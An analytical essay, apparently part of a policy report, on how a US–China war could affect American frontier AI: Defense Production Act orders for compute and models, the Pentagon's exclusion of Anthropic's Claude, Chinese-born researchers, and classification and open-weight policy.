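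Computing power for the military doesn't have to come out of research. A lab could cut off its free users first, since they bring in the least money, and the military would be a paying customer. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which is small next to OpenAI's annual revenue of $20 billion. Military demand could grow a great deal and still be a modest part of the labs' business.

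### Losing engineers

In the extended model that Whitfill and colleagues sketch, losing a tenth of research staff cuts total research effort by about 7%, while losing a tenth of the compute for experiments cuts it by about 3%. AI agents could replace only some of the lost staff, and the senior researchers who choose the experiments would be the hardest to replace.

Adapting models to classified networks and training small models for drones are mostly not frontier research, but they use some of the same people. The government wouldn't need to draft them, because companies that have to fill military orders must assign staff to the work, and some researchers would volunteer. The US Army began recruiting from the technology industry in June 2025, when it commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology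 officer.

### How the Defense Production Act works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I covers compulsory orders, Title III lets the government pay companies to expand, and Title VII contains general provisions, including one for voluntary agreements between companies.

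The usual tool under Title I is the rated order. Suppose the Air Force wants 50,000 H100-equivalents from a cloud company that has rented them to OpenAI:

1. The Air Force puts a priority rating on its contract. The ordinary rating is DO. A higher one, DX, is for a few programs of the greatest importance. Both come ahead of all unrated orders.
2. The cloud company has to accept the order, with a few exceptions. If it has already promised the chips to another customer with a DO or DX rating, it has to offer the Air Force the earliest date it can, as SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025) explains. Only a DX order can push aside an earlier DO order.
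3. The company takes the chips from customers without a rating. OpenAI would lose about 3% of the compute it was using at the end of 2025. The Act protects the cloud company if OpenAI sues for breach of contract.
4. If the cloud company needs more servers or cables to fill the order, it puts the same rating on its own purchases, and its suppliers have to do likewise.

These ratings bind companies in the United States, but not SK Hynix in South Korea or Tokyo Electron in Japan. Both governments have, however, signed nonbinding agreements to help with American priority requests.

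Allocation goes further than rated orders, because the president decides how a scarce good is divided among everyone who wants it. To control a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military can't get enough of it without seriously disrupting that market. AI accelerators would easily meet that test after the loss of Taiwan. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War but has barely used the power since. The government could in principle use allocation to pool the country's AI chips, but officials have no recent experience running such a system.

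Voluntary agreements are the least coercive of the three. The government brings competitors together to plan production, and the Act gives them a defense against antitrust lawsuits. Labs short of chips could use one to share experimental results, so that they don't all waste compute on the same failed ideas.

Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A House bill would renew them for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies, which would include a war with China. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still awarding money under the Act in late October. Such awards can draw on money already set aside, so they don't prove that the compulsory powers are still in force. A lapse might matter little in a war. When the Act expired in October 1990, three months before the Gulf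 War, the government used other laws to put military orders first.

### Models and cloud services under the Act

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the military has a well-established legal claim to priority access to existing products, including software and computing services. If the military wanted the same model as everyone else, only sooner, a lab would have little ground to refuse.

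A company that built a cluster only for its own research may be able to refuse military orders for computing time. The rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) let a supplier refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept orders up to the amount or share it sold. So xAI, which has rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, would probably have to accept military orders for as much computing as it rented out. The Commerce Department can set these exceptions aside, and in a war it probably would.

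Lawyers disagree most about orders that change the model or the terms of its use. Rozenshtein separates two demands:

- The government might want a model without the lab's contractual limits on its use. It could argue that the product is the same and only the terms differ. The lab could answer that the limits are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government.
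- The government might order the lab to retrain the model without its built-in restraints. That looks much more like a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly say that a company must make something it doesn't already sell. A court might also treat forced retraining as compelled speech.

Of the two demands, retraining would slow AI development more, because it would take researchers away from work on the next model. A company would still probably comply first and sue afterwards, since refusing an order is a crime.

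### Anthropic and the Department of War

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026. Anthropic's contract with the military barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Al Jazeera, the military was already using Claude in classified systems and reportedly used it during the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The same month, Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

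On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards (Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026)). Anthropic refused, and Hegseth excluded the company instead of compelling it. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that calling a product a risk contradicts claiming that the country can't do without it.

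Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers a risk from "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

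The majority accepted the department's fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

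On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its contracts.

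The dispute has not visibly slowed Anthropic. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on November 19, according to Adevărul. A lab that the military excludes also keeps its chips and staff for its own work. Keeping them would be harder in a war with China, when the department might not be able to do without one of the strongest models and would have more reason to use the Act.

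### What fighting sped up in Ukraine and Israel

Ukraine shows how fast a war can lead engineers to develop small models. Within about three years of the invasion, Ukrainian engineers had trained models on battlefield video to steer a drone over the last stretch to its target, using cheap chips. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that this raised the drone's chance of hitting the target from 10–20% to 70–80%. But the technology had barely spread by 2024, when Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly two million drones in all.

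None of that was frontier work. When Ukraine decided to build a national language model in 2025, it started from Google's open-weight Gemma. Similarly, Kempkey and colleagues find that human skill, not AI knowledge, has so far spread from war zones to Mexican drug cartels.

Israel came closer to using frontier models. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that by March 2024 the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The military used them partly to transcribe and translate intercepted messages. Israel's best-known targeting system, the Gospel, predated the war. A former head of the Israeli military said that it produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had once found 50 a year. These numbers measure speed, and critics dispute how accurate the targets were.

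Israel also called up around 15% of its technology workers in the first weeks of the war, by industry estimates. The New York Times reported in 2025 that reservists who worked at Google, Microsoft and Meta helped soldiers build new AI tools, including a language model trained on Arabic. They applied methods that American labs had already developed, and Israel rented models from companies in countries that weren't at war. In a US–China war, the United States would be fighting while also developing the frontier models.

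### When military demand speeds up frontier AI

Economists disagree about whether the Second World War sped up American technology. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places with more research funded by the government's wartime research office became centers of new technology, with effects on patenting, jobs and new companies that lasted until at least the 1970s. Alexander Field argues that mobilization lowered productivity growth. He estimates that American factories got less output from the same labor and machines in 1948 than in 1941, because the war forced them into unfamiliar products and caused shortages. Both can be right, since Gross and Sampat compare favored places and fields with others, while Field looks at manufacturing as a whole. Vannevar Bush, who ran the research office, warned in 1945 that the war had diverted scientists from fundamental questions. For AI, this history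 suggests that military research can bring lasting gains in the fields the government chooses while holding back other work.

Frontier AI development would therefore gain if the government ordered better models, not just more use of existing ones. Leaders would probably do so only if they thought a new model could help win the war. Cyber operations are most likely to persuade them, because officials could see within weeks whether a better model found more flaws in Chinese networks.

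The war would also have to look likely to last until a new model was ready, and the government would have to move chips from civilian uses to research. If the five labs moved half the compute that serves their customers into research, research compute would rise by 50%, equal to about five months of peacetime growth. That is more than the heaviest military use in the estimate would take away.

The Act could help here, because a DX rating on an order for a new model would put that lab's training runs ahead of almost everything else in American data centers. The Manhattan Project struggled with a middling priority rating until September 1942, when its new director, General Leslie Groves, secured the right to use the highest one. It still took nearly three more years to produce a bomb.

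## Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories

In a war with China, American labs could lose some of the people who design their models. About a third of the leading AI researchers in the United States earned their undergraduate degrees in China. The US government could bar many of them from the labs, the Chinese government could press them to return, and some would leave by choice. Their loss would probably delay American AI by months, much less than losing Taiwan's chips would.

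### How many there are

The best-known count comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. It took random samples of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that rejects about three-quarters of submissions, and traced the career of every author. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. Its Chinese total therefore leaves out people born in China who went to college in the United States, and includes naturalized Americans who earned their first degree in China.

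Two newer counts use the same method. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA* reports one by The Economist. The other is Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which used AI tools to trace far more people. The table's Carnegie share is calculated from the raw numbers in Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, and its 2022 MacroPolo share comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

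| Count | Sample | Chinese first degree, among authors working in the US |
|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 | 675 authors of 175 papers | 27% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 | 867 authors of 186 papers | 38% |
| The Economist, 2025 | Nearly 4,000 authors of 600 papers | About 35% |
| Carnegie Endowment, 2025 | 10,280 authors with traceable education | About 36% |

The last three figures are too close to show a trend. MacroPolo's margin of error was 7 points for the whole sample and larger for the subset working in the United States.

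Conference authors include many professors and students, so these shares don't describe the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. The Economist adds that Chinese researchers may have stronger reasons to publish at NeurIPS, while much of America's best talent works in labs that publish little. Of the 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, it found that 15% had a degree from a Chinese institution, but that list includes marketing and design staff. On a leaked list of Meta's new superintelligence team, half the researchers came from China. A fair guess is that 15% to 40% of research staff across the big labs come from China.

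Nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese-born researchers that separates citizens, permanent residents and visa holders, whose legal positions in a war would be very different, but some of the split can be inferred. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens of all nationalities made up nearly half of new AI-relevant PhD graduates. Chinese applicants often wait years for permanent residence because the law caps each country's share of green cards, and citizenship usually takes at least five more years. Most Chinese researchers who finished a doctorate after 2020 are therefore probably still on visas or recently became residents, while many who finished before 2012 could be citizens by now.

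Most of these researchers have stayed in the United States so far. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Sheehan and Zhuang followed up, six years later, on the 100 Chinese-trained authors in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies. Ten had gone to China, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, and three had gone elsewhere.

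The next generation of Chinese researchers is less likely to come to the United States. The Carnegie Endowment found that 69% of Chinese-trained authors worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* points out that these numbers may not yet reflect visa limits and cuts in research funding, because many people in the sample chose where to study years ago.

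### What Washington could do

The harshest law available, the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, lets the president detain or deport "natives, citizens, denizens, or subjects" of a hostile country who are 14 or older and not naturalized. It covers permanent residents and, because it includes "natives", perhaps also someone born in China who now holds a Canadian passport.

Invoking the Alien Enemies Act requires a declared war, or an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign government. Congress last declared war in 1942, so the president would probably have to claim an invasion or incursion. President Trump did that in March 2025 against alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, and his use of the Act has been litigated since. A Chinese missile strike on Guam, which is American territory, would be a far stronger basis for invoking it.

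Other powers need no declaration of war:

| Status | Alien Enemies Act | Visa cancellation | Export rules on sharing technology | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen | No | No | No | Possible, though family in China counts against it |
| Permanent resident | Yes | No, but the government can open a deportation case | No | No, apart from rare limited access |
| Chinese citizen on a visa | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, apart from rare limited access |

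The State Department can revoke a visa at any time, and the president can suspend entry for whole groups. A 2020 proclamation already keeps out graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie count, has called for the proclamation's repeal, according to ifeng's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026).

Export rules could restrict the work of Chinese researchers. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague on a visa, American law treats that as an export to China, and the employer needs a license. These rules have mostly covered chip technology, not methods for training models. But the Commerce Department could add training methods within weeks, and labs would then need a license for each Chinese visa holder they wanted to keep on frontier work.

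On June 12, 2026, the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's frontier model Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. A similar order covering unreleased models would shut non-citizen researchers out of the systems they were building.

The government would have far less power over naturalized citizens than over noncitizens. A 1971 law forbids it to detain citizens without an act of Congress. The government could still pressure employers, who might move Chinese-born citizens off sensitive work to avoid trouble.

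### What Beijing could do

China can most easily control people who are inside China. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that new rules let China bar citizens from leaving for months or years if they breach export controls in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid traveling to the United States. A researcher from a Californian lab who was visiting parents in Hangzhou when a war began might not be allowed to leave.

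Beijing could also call its citizens home. Its 2010 mobilization law obliges most working-age adults to do defense work if the state requires it. Chinese police can't enforce that in the United States, but they can visit a researcher's parents in China. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to force a former official to return from New Jersey, in which the organizers flew his 82-year-old father to the United States to plead with him. He was a corruption suspect, but the same method could be used on any researcher with family in China, including American citizens.

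Recalling researchers would have a drawback for Beijing, since one who stays in an American lab and passes on the lab's findings may be more useful than one who comes home. The same possibility would lead American officials to suspect people who had done nothing wrong.

### What happened before

In 1940 US Army intelligence advised against employing Enrico Fermi on secret work, calling him "undoubtedly a Fascist", though he had left Italy because his wife was Jewish. From the time the United States entered the war until October 1942, he was an enemy alien and needed permission to travel. Seven weeks later his team in Chicago ran the first nuclear chain reaction. General Groves drafted a request to intern Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first conceived of the chain reaction, but the secretary of war refused it. The Manhattan Project got its reactor partly because officials made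 exceptions to their own rules for scientists they couldn't replace.

That openness also let in Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee whom Britain had interned in 1940. He came to Los Alamos with the British team and gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Historians usually think he saved the Soviets a year or two. But a rule based on birthplace would have missed Theodore Hall, who passed on much of the same design and was born in New York.

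In 1942 the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them citizens. A federal commission later found no documented case of espionage or sabotage among them, and in 1988 Congress apologized and paid survivors $20,000 each. In Hawaii, by contrast, the Army interned fewer than 2,000 of some 158,000 people of Japanese descent, even though Japan had attacked the islands. They were more than a third of the population, and the islands couldn't run without them. AI labs would argue that they can't run without their Chinese-born researchers either, and that argument might well succeed.

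People who warn against expulsion usually cite Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties, and the US government then kept him from leaving for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the missile program. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official at the time, called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China also had Soviet help with missiles until 1960, so the program's success was not all due to Qian. But his expertise was still useful after five years, whereas knowledge of how to train a frontier model would probably be out of date by then.

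The most recent precedent is the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in 2021, of whom only about a quarter had been convicted. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) used the addresses on scientific papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions. Departures rose by about 75% after the program began, and by 2021 about two-thirds of those leaving went to China. Some of that increase came during the pandemic, and the data cover all of science. The Carnegie follow-up suggests a much smaller loss in AI, where American salaries were rising fast.

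Polls exaggerate how many researchers will leave the United States. In a March 2025 Nature survey cited in RIETI's *China in Transition*, about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers there were considering leaving, but far fewer have gone. A war, however, would force some of them to leave.

### The case for exclusion

Stealing AI methods is easier than stealing chips, because a few pages of notes can describe a training method that took thousands of experiments to find. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who had worked at Google, of economic espionage for copying more than 2,000 pages about its AI computing systems while setting up a company in China. Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to taking secrets about self-driving cars as he prepared to join a Chinese carmaker.

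There are probably more espionage cases than the courts have seen. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said he was 90% sure that China has spies in both companies. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* also quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who called the claim irresponsible. Coxon gave no evidence, but the big labs would be an obvious target for any intelligence service.

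A spy could do more damage in a war than in peacetime, because Chinese labs short of chips would gain most from better methods. A saboteur could also corrupt a training run or damage a cluster that nobody could replace. People who think one well-placed insider could hand over a year of research will accept a lot of unfairness to Chinese-born researchers to keep that insider out.

Whether excluding Chinese-born staff would work depends on how much information leaks through them rather than through hacking, bribed Americans and ordinary gossip between labs. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel 2026) argues for vetting people according to their individual risk, which would let labs keep recruiting abroad. A lab can also limit what each employee sees, which protects it against spies of every nationality but slows work somewhat.

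Opponents of exclusion think it would mostly hurt the United States. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, sees little sign of new investment on the scale needed to offset the harm. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* lists pushing out Chinese talent as one way the United States could squander its lead. Headcounts would also miss the loss of what Li, an analyst at the Singapore institute RSIS, calls the "tacit layer" in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), the know-how that people carry with them and rarely write down.

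### What the labs would lose

The extended model that Whitfill and colleagues sketch gives a rough estimate of the loss. In it, staff have a weight, α, of about 0.67 in research effort. If a lab loses a third of its researchers and keeps its chips, effort falls to (2/3)^0.67, or 76% of what it was. If the rate of discovery falls in proportion and the stock of chips is fixed, the lab will take three years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in 2.3 years, leaving it nearly nine months behind.

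The answer depends on α, which could be well off. The table shows how far behind a lab would be after three years.

| What limits research | Loses a tenth | Loses a third |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly chips (α = 0.33) | 1 month | 4–5 months |
| Both, as estimated for OpenAI (α = 0.67) | 2–3 months | 8–9 months |
| Only staff (α = 1) | 3–4 months | 12 months |

The first row might be closest to the truth after a chip cutoff, because chips would be scarce and the lab could give departed researchers' share to those who remained. Labs would lose roughly a tenth of their researchers if the government barred Chinese non-citizens, assuming that non-citizens are half of the Chinese-trained group and that this group makes up 20% of researchers. A lab would lose a third only if a purge included citizens, or if its team depended on Chinese talent as much as Meta's does.

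These figures give every researcher equal weight, but senior researchers matter more because they choose the experiments. If losing a third of them also wasted a fifth of the remaining experiments, the middle estimate would rise from nearly nine months to between ten and eleven. Promotions, recruits from India and South Korea, and AI agents would offset some of the loss.

Expelling Chinese-born researchers could help China more than it hurt the United States, because they would take with them knowledge of the newest American methods, which Chinese labs lack. Chinese labs don't need the extra staff. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers had never held a post outside China. But if methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, a Chinese lab one year behind could gain as much by learning the newest ones from returning researchers as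 by having 3.5 times as many chips. Washington would therefore have good reason to keep these researchers in the country even if it barred them from the labs.

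## Classification, publication and open weights

In a war, both governments would try to keep AI research secret. This would change less in the United States than in China, because by late 2026 American labs already shared little of their work, far less than Chinese labs did.

### How open frontier AI still is

American frontier labs have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to the models, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. They also keep most of their training methods private. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave the model's test scores but not its size, training data or training compute. The labs still publish safety tests, some research on how models work internally, and a few weaker open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma. A rival could learn from these publications what the best models can do, but very little about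 how to build one.

Chinese labs give away much more. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and Moonshot release capable open-weight models every few months, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Companies abroad build on them. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, turned out to be a version of DeepSeek V3. Chinese labs hold back their training data and training code, but in January 2025 DeepSeek described its methods for training reasoning models so fully that outside groups reproduced them on a small scale within weeks.

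Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. The lag is longer in some fields, such as hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares public tests with private ones, suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the average lag seven or eight months. But companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, according to the post, which would exaggerate the gap.

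Beijing has begun to tighten its control over the models. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export licenses for the weights, source code and architecture of large models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three tests, any one of which would bring a model under the rules:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
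- It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no Chinese model had passed the first test by October 20, and that the largest training runs were at about a fifth of the limit. Four models had passed the second test. The top-ten test is so vague that it could cover many more.

China's draft export controls would exempt anything a lab has already published and might grant automatic licenses for open releases. The rules were still a proposal on December 3, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered to release models openly. But Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights,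 as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. President Xi called for both open source and "security and controllability" in the same speech, and Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance them (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In a war, officials could refuse every license under these rules.

### The American legal tools

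Under the executive order that has governed classification since 2009, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or pays someone to produce. A training method that Anthropic develops with its own money doesn't qualify. If the Pentagon paid for the work, or if a lab trained a model on the government-owned AI infrastructure proposed in the 2027 budget request, officials could classify the results from the start, and the results would be secret unless they chose otherwise.

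Information about nuclear weapons is subject to a stricter rule. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* explains that ordinary information stays public until an official classifies it, whereas "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private lab. The government has applied the rule to private research a few times, including work on separating uranium with lasers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But the Act limits restricted data to the design and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy. That definition might cover bomb-making information inside an AI model, but not the model's weights or training method. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI research automatically secret.

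The government can also stop inventors from disclosing what they try to patent. Once an agency head decides that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). In 2018, 5,792 orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They have sometimes covered computer science. In 1978 the government imposed one on George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had designed an encryption device, and withdrew it two months later after a public outcry. AI labs could mostly avoid such orders by not applying for patents, and they already keep their best training methods secret.

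Export control is the tool most likely to matter, because it covers private technology that the government didn't fund. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the control list, but not published weights, using the same 10²⁶ threshold that China later proposed. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally removed the weights category on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

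Officials can also act quickly without the list. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a license. The Commerce Department withdrew it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the order was lawful, because the rules normally treat only the transfer of things like weights or code as an export, and people who send prompts to a model never see either. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks weights fit export law best, but notes that a control on weights might shut out foreign employees needed to fix the model.

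Stopping an American company from publishing weights would be harder, since the export rules exempt published software and courts haven't settled whether weights are protected speech. In a war, though, the labs would probably agree to withhold their weights without a lawsuit. Neither government could recall weights that were already public, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

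### The fission papers of 1940

In 1940, American physicists kept nuclear fission research secret without a law requiring it. Fission had become public early in 1939, and physicists published nearly a hundred papers on it that year. Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to withhold results on whether a chain reaction was possible, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused. In April 1939 the group published its finding that each fission released several neutrons, enough in principle to sustain a chain reaction. Within days, scientists in Hamburg and Göttingen had written to the German government about it.

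The agreement came a year later, when Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission. A committee decided which ones to hold back. Those papers kept their original submission dates so that their authors wouldn't lose credit, and many were published in 1946. One, by Louis Turner of Princeton, suggested that common uranium could be turned into a new element that would fission easily, now called plutonium.

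The agreement seems to have hurt Germany most in its choice of reactor design. Enrico Fermi's group had found that pure graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to work in a reactor, and it kept the measurement secret. In Heidelberg in 1941, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies attacked repeatedly. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because some German scientists suspected the impurities and the army may have thought pure graphite too expensive. Withholding Turner's paper achieved less, since Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out a similar idea in Germany in July 1940.

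Secrecy can give away the work it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading Western fission researchers had stopped publishing, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If the best-known AI researchers stopped appearing at conferences during a war, Chinese officials would conclude that they were doing secret military work, though they would probably suspect this anyway.

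The agreement did the Americans little harm, because the most important physicists were soon working together and could tell one another what the journals left out. The later rules inside the Manhattan Project, which limited each person to the information their own job required, did more harm. Szilard claimed after the war that those rules had delayed the bomb by more than a year. General Groves thought they were essential to good security, and nobody can test either view. But the rules were clearly dangerous at Oak Ridge, where workers who didn't know they were handling bomb material stored it in ways that could have started an accidental chain reaction, and physicists from Los Alamos had to go there to explain the danger.

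### What secrecy would do to the pace

Secrecy slows research when each lab has to keep its findings to itself, because labs then repeat work that others have already done. It could speed research up if the government put the labs into one project and let them tell each other everything.

A rough model with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 useful improvements to find in a year, and each of five labs has a 30% chance of finding any particular one. Outside researchers find and publish 20 of them. In peacetime, each lab also learns, within the year, half of what the other labs find, through papers, rumors and people who change jobs.

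| Arrangement | Improvements one lab can use |
|---|---|
| Peacetime | 65 |
| Labs stop sharing, outsiders still publish | 44 |
| Labs stop sharing, outsiders stop publishing | 30 |
| One joint project, outsiders stop publishing | 83 |

If the government gave five labs separate classified contracts and forbade them to talk, each would make less than half its usual progress on methods. If it combined the labs, progress would be about a quarter faster than in peacetime. The model exaggerates both effects because real labs tend to try the same ideas and so have less to learn from one another. It also assumes that people inside the joint project speak freely, which Groves's rules were meant to prevent. Los Alamos partly escaped those rules because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on a weekly meeting where the scientists could discuss the whole problem.

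Secrecy also takes time to set up. An ordinary top-secret clearance took roughly eight months in 2025, and while researchers waited, a lab would have to split its teams by who had clearance. Officials can rush clearances. Oppenheimer had been running Los Alamos for months when Groves ordered security staff to clear him despite their objections. Moving training runs onto classified networks would be harder to rush, because the labs depend on commercial data centers and on software that outsiders maintain.

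Outside researchers would suffer most. Universities and startups can't afford to train frontier models, so they study and adapt open ones. If new releases stopped, they would still have the models they had downloaded, but these would become less useful each month. Their work does reach frontier developers. FlashAttention, a 2022 method from Stanford that lets chips process long texts with less memory traffic, spread quickly through the industry. Daniel Gross, the economist who studied the wartime research office, also examined more than 11,000 patent applications that the American government kept secret during the Second World War. The secrecy seems to have kept the inventions hidden, but it also reduced later inventions that built on them, and companies that received many secrecy orders moved their research into other fields.

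More secrecy could widen the American lead even while slowing both countries, because Chinese labs would lose the chance to learn from American ones. The gain would be limited, since American labs are already secretive and Chinese labs now learn mostly by using American products rather than reading about them. To stop that, Washington would have to cut off access to the products, which would be harder than restricting chips because accounts are easier to smuggle.

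### Joint research with China

Stanford's AI Index counted about 10,000 AI papers in 2021 with authors in both the United States and China. That was more than for any other pair of countries and about four times the 2010 figure, but only about 2% of all AI papers. WIRED found a similar share at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, where 141 of 5,290 papers, or just under 3%, had authors at institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024.

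Most of this joint research is probably university work, and losing all of it would have little effect on the next generation of frontier models. But the two countries use each other's research more than the number of joint papers suggests. WIRED also found 63 papers with American authors that used Alibaba's Qwen models, and 106 with Chinese authors that used Meta's Llama. Occasionally a single exchange matters a great deal. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's lab in Beijing published a way of connecting the layers of a neural network so that much deeper ones could be trained, and nearly every frontier model now uses it. The draft Chinese rules would make licenses for joint research almost automatic, but neither government would probably allow such research during a war.

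### What would show first

Within a year, clearances, divided teams and new networks would delay the labs' work, and the labs would stop hearing about one another's experiments. Startups and universities would notice the missing open models almost as soon. A Chinese lab used to matching American releases within months would also learn that year what it could no longer copy.

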